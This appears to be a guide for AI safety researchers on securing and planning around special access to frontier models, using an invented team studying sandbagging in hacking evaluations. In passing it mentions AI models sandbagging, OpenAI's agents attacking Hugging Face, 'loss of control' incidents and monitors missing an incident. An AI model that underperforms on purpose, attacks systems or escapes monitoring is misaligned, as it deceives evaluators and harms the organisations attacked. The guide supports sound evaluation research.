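| Select agents | Registration under federal regulations | The health or agriculture department | None; work stops at once | To the secretary within 30 days (180 for an individual), then the courts | Suspended laboratories can return, after about eight months at Fort Detrick |
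| Modified seeds | Licence between company and university | The company, under the contract | Whatever the contract says | Whatever the contract says | Scientists can do most research on seed already on sale |
| Locked software | Three-year exemption from copyright law | The Librarian of Congress, or nobody petitions to renew it | The expiry date is known from the start | Public comments before the decision, then the courts | Security research renewed in every round since 2015; AI request refused in 2024 |
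| Platform data (vetted researchers) | EU regulation | The national regulator | The researcher can respond before access ends | National courts | First requests launched in 2026 |

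## How to judge whether an arrangement will last

Before depending on special access, a researcher can work out who could end it, how likely that is and what the project would lose. The steps below use the example of an invented team of five at a university in Leeds. The team wants 18 months with the helpful-only version of one American developer's model, to find out whether it sandbags in tests of hacking ability and which methods detect this.

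### List everyone who can stop the work

The team starts a table with a row for each person or body that could end its access. In each row, it records how much notice it would get and what remedy it would have, taking both from the documents it will sign.

| Who | Instrument | Notice due | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's security staff | Suspension | Often none | An appeal, if the agreement includes one |
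| The developer's management | Ending the agreement, letting it lapse, or retiring the model | Whatever the agreement sets; usually none for a lapse | A minimum term or automatic renewal |
| A supplier the developer needs, such as a cloud company | Ending its service to the developer | None to the team | Another provider |
| The US government, by order | Licence requirement | None | A licence application, or a lawsuit that will probably be too slow |
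| The US government, by request | A conversation with the developer | None | A clause that limits how long the developer may pause |
| A partner that runs the test environment | Pausing its tests | Whatever its contract sets | A second copy of the environment |
| The university | Withholding approval or a signature | None | Clearance before the start date |
| The funder | Ending the grant | Whatever the grant sets | Costs already incurred |

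Access also depends on the AI company's own suppliers, which are easy to overlook. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes commercial terms from June 2025 that let Anthropic suspend its service if a vendor it depends on cuts it off, without owing the customer anything for the loss. According to ConductAtlas' *Service Termination and Suspension Rights*, Anthropic can also close an account for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it believes the customer broke the terms. Under those terms, the Leeds team, which needs about 550 days of access, could count on 30 at most.

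Remedies often look weaker than notice terms. In an earlier version of its *Business Terms*, OpenAI promised "reasonable efforts" to warn customers before a suspension and let them fix the problem. A customer with a complaint had to spend 60 days, half of a four-month term, trying to settle it informally before starting arbitration. OpenAI also capped most damages at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, so a researcher using free credits might have recovered nothing.

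Under a 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, a customer's remedy for losing depth of access was to end the agreement. OpenAI would notify the customer if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and the customer then had five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. This right didn't cover beta or evaluation features, and special access could easily count as one of these. Developers revise these terms, so the team should read the current ones and have its own agreement state that it overrides them.

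### Look for single points of failure

Next, the team crosses out one dependency at a time and asks what work could continue the following morning.

- **One developer.** If it closes the account, everything stops.
- **One model version.** If the agreement names particular models, as Apollo's with OpenAI does, the project ends when the developer retires the one it needs.
- **One nationality rule.** Four of the five are British, so an order like the one in June 2026 would leave at most the one American with access.
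- **One official.** A single manager at the developer approved the project and made some promises by phone. If that manager leaves, nobody else there may know about them. In government, one Commerce Secretary's letter was enough to close two models.

Adding a second arrangement helps only if it doesn't share the weakness of the first. Another American developer answers to the same Commerce Department and may rent computers from the same cloud company. An arrangement with a French developer, or a model running on the university's own machines, would have different weaknesses.

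### Estimate the odds

Suppose the team expects the developer to interrupt its access 0.3 times a year on average, a government 0.2 times and everything else 0.1 times. These rates are invented to show the method. If interruptions arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none over a period is exp(−rate × time), where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. The rates add up to 0.6 a year, or 0.9 expected interruptions over 1.5 years, so the chance of keeping access without interruption for that long is exp(−0.9), about 41%.

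| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of no interruption in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended access | exp(−0.6 × 1.5) | 41% |
| Four-month terms, each renewal 80% likely | 41% × 0.8⁴ | 17% |
| One 18-month term that the developer can't cut short | exp(−0.3 × 1.5) | 64% |
| The same term, but the developer may suspend for security (0.1 a year) | exp(−0.4 × 1.5) | 55% |

Eighteen months of access takes five four-month terms, and so four renewals. Even if each renewal were 95% likely, the team would have about an 81% chance of keeping access throughout. A long term therefore helps the team more than a friendly relationship with the person who signs the renewals.

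A project that needs eighteen months of access may not be able to get an arrangement that long. Even Apollo's pilot lasted less than a quarter of that time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire for AI developers, one company said the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before a release was more than three weeks, and another said more than two weeks.

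Access through a second developer with the same interruption rates would also help. The chance that at least one of the two accounts ran for 18 months without a break would be 65% if interruptions to each were independent, and 59% if a government interruption always closed both.

The assumption that developer and government interruptions are independent is doubtful. The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to stop its outside cyber evaluations as well. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. So one event can lead to both a developer's pause and government action. If a third of the developer's interruptions coincided with government ones, the team would face 0.5 separate interruptions a year instead of 0.6, and its chance under open-ended access would be 47%. The long term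 would still give 64%, so the developer's promise would help less than the table suggests.

It is also doubtful that the risk of losing access stays constant, because problems cluster around launches and incidents. The June order came three days after a release. A study that spans three launches is probably at greater risk of losing access than one of the same length that spans one, and renewal is probably less likely just after a harsh report.

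The calculation is still useful for deciding where to spend effort. Suppose the team thought the government's rate was 0.6 and the developer's only 0.1. Its chance of keeping access would be 30%, and a promise the developer was certain to keep would raise that to just 35%. The team would do better to look for a model the US government couldn't restrict.

### Count what an interruption costs

An interruption in access delays research for longer than the interruption lasts. Suppose the Leeds team loses access for 18 days, as Anthropic's customers did in June. When access returns, the team needs perhaps ten days to set up logins and tools again and rerun a standard set of prompts to check whether the model still behaves as before. If the developer has moved the team to a newer version in the meantime, the earlier results can't be compared with later ones, and repeating the essential experiments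 might take another six weeks, bringing the total delay to 70 days.

It can be hard to tell how much a change of version matters, even afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 about 126 points on its index of general ability and the June 2023 version about 122. That difference is half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but the margins of error overlap, so part of the drop may be noise. A team that switched versions halfway through a study couldn't have known whether its treatment, the new version or chance had changed its results.

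A paper that misses an annual conference's deadline by a week may wait months for the next suitable conference. A doctoral student's funding ends on a fixed day even if the research is delayed. An external evaluator's report can't affect the decision to launch a model if it arrives after the launch.

The 41% in the first row of the table is the chance of no interruption at all. At the same rates, the chance of at most one interruption is 77%. A team that can design its study to survive one interruption gains more than it would from the uninterruptible 18-month term, and it doesn't need anyone's permission.

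### Choose protections

Each protection guards against particular rows in the first table, and somebody pays for it.

| Protection | What it guards against | Cost to the developer | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer term | Non-renewal | Staff time, and longer exposure to leaks | Fewer chances to renegotiate depth |
| Overlap between versions | Retirement | Hardware for two models at once | Queries and weeks spent running both |
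| Wind-down period | Sudden endings | Keeping open an account it wants to close | Monitoring, and no new experiments |
| Reasons and an appeal | Mistakes | A senior person's time, and perhaps a confidential reason | Very little |
| Second provider | One developer's decisions | Nothing | Another application, contract and set of baseline tests |
| Saved outputs | Loss of evidence | Sensitive answers stored outside its control | Secure storage |
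| Open-weight fallback | Any remote cutoff | Nothing | Computers, and a weaker or different model |

Developers have a security reason to resist longer terms. Hurel and colleagues rate lasting access as a medium risk even when an outsider can only send prompts, because someone who questions a model systematically for months can learn a good deal about it. The Leeds team could offer to pass a new security check every six months, which would address this worry without making each renewal a new decision about the project's merits.

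Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and forbid them to log answers in a form useful for training a copy of the model. But a team that destroys everything can't defend its findings. It could keep the prompts, scores, settings and exact version name, while the developer stores the dangerous answers until a stated date after publication. Under the older OpenAI business terms, customers owned their outputs, but OpenAI deleted its copies within 30 days of the end of the agreement, so a researcher on ordinary terms should download results throughout the project.

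Overlap between model versions helps only if the team runs the same baseline on both, so that it can measure the difference between them and allow for it later. Even two weeks may be enough if the prompts are ready.

A developer can easily agree to give a written reason for a suspension, name a person to hear appeals and let a team keep its scores. A team with little bargaining power should probably ask for those before it asks for a long term.

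The team can also protect itself by dividing the study into stages that each answer a question worth publishing. On the invented rates, a single four-month stage has a chance of exp(−0.6 × 4/12), or about 82%, of finishing without interruption, whereas an 18-month design on four-month terms has a 17% chance of running as planned. Some questions can't be divided this way. A study of how a model's behaviour changes over a year and a half needs the full period, and a team that can get only short terms should think hard before promising that study to a funder.

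### Prepare an open-weight fallback

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a copy on the university's own machines keeps running regardless of what the developer or the US government decides. A local copy is the only item in the table that protects against every kind of remote cutoff.

How well an open model can substitute for a restricted one depends on the task. The latest estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from 16 October 2026, puts the best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Epoch's May estimate of the lag across abilities in general was four months. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2, the previous version, four to seven months behind, with the larger gap on longer tasks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for earlier open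 models.

A lag in months can make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because it measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, not how far ahead the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), a commentator's forecast, adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well. Open models are probably even further behind the unreleased models that many holders of special access are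 studying.

Even so, open models can now do serious work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who loses trusted access could still do a lot with such a model. Research on a model's internals may even be easier, since downloading a model gives researchers the white-box access that developers rarely grant.

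Open models can't replace studies of one developer's product. Researchers can't learn from GLM-5.3 whether OpenAI's next model sandbags, whether Anthropic's classifiers hold up or how a company's monitors missed an incident. Open models are also a poor guide to what the most capable systems will do first, which many pre-release evaluations are meant to find out.

Running an open-weight model also takes planning. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of fast memory, which is beyond most university laboratories. The Leeds team can choose a smaller model or rent a hosted copy, though a host can also close an account. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best systems from a year or less earlier. Future releases are less certain.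 Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to run short of money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. The team should therefore download its fallback model before the study begins.

The team should also test the fallback in the first month by running the same pilot on both models. If the same methods work best on both, the half of the project that searches for ways to catch sandbagging could probably move to the open model. The other half, which tests whether this developer's model sandbags, can't move, so the team should do that half first, while it still has access.
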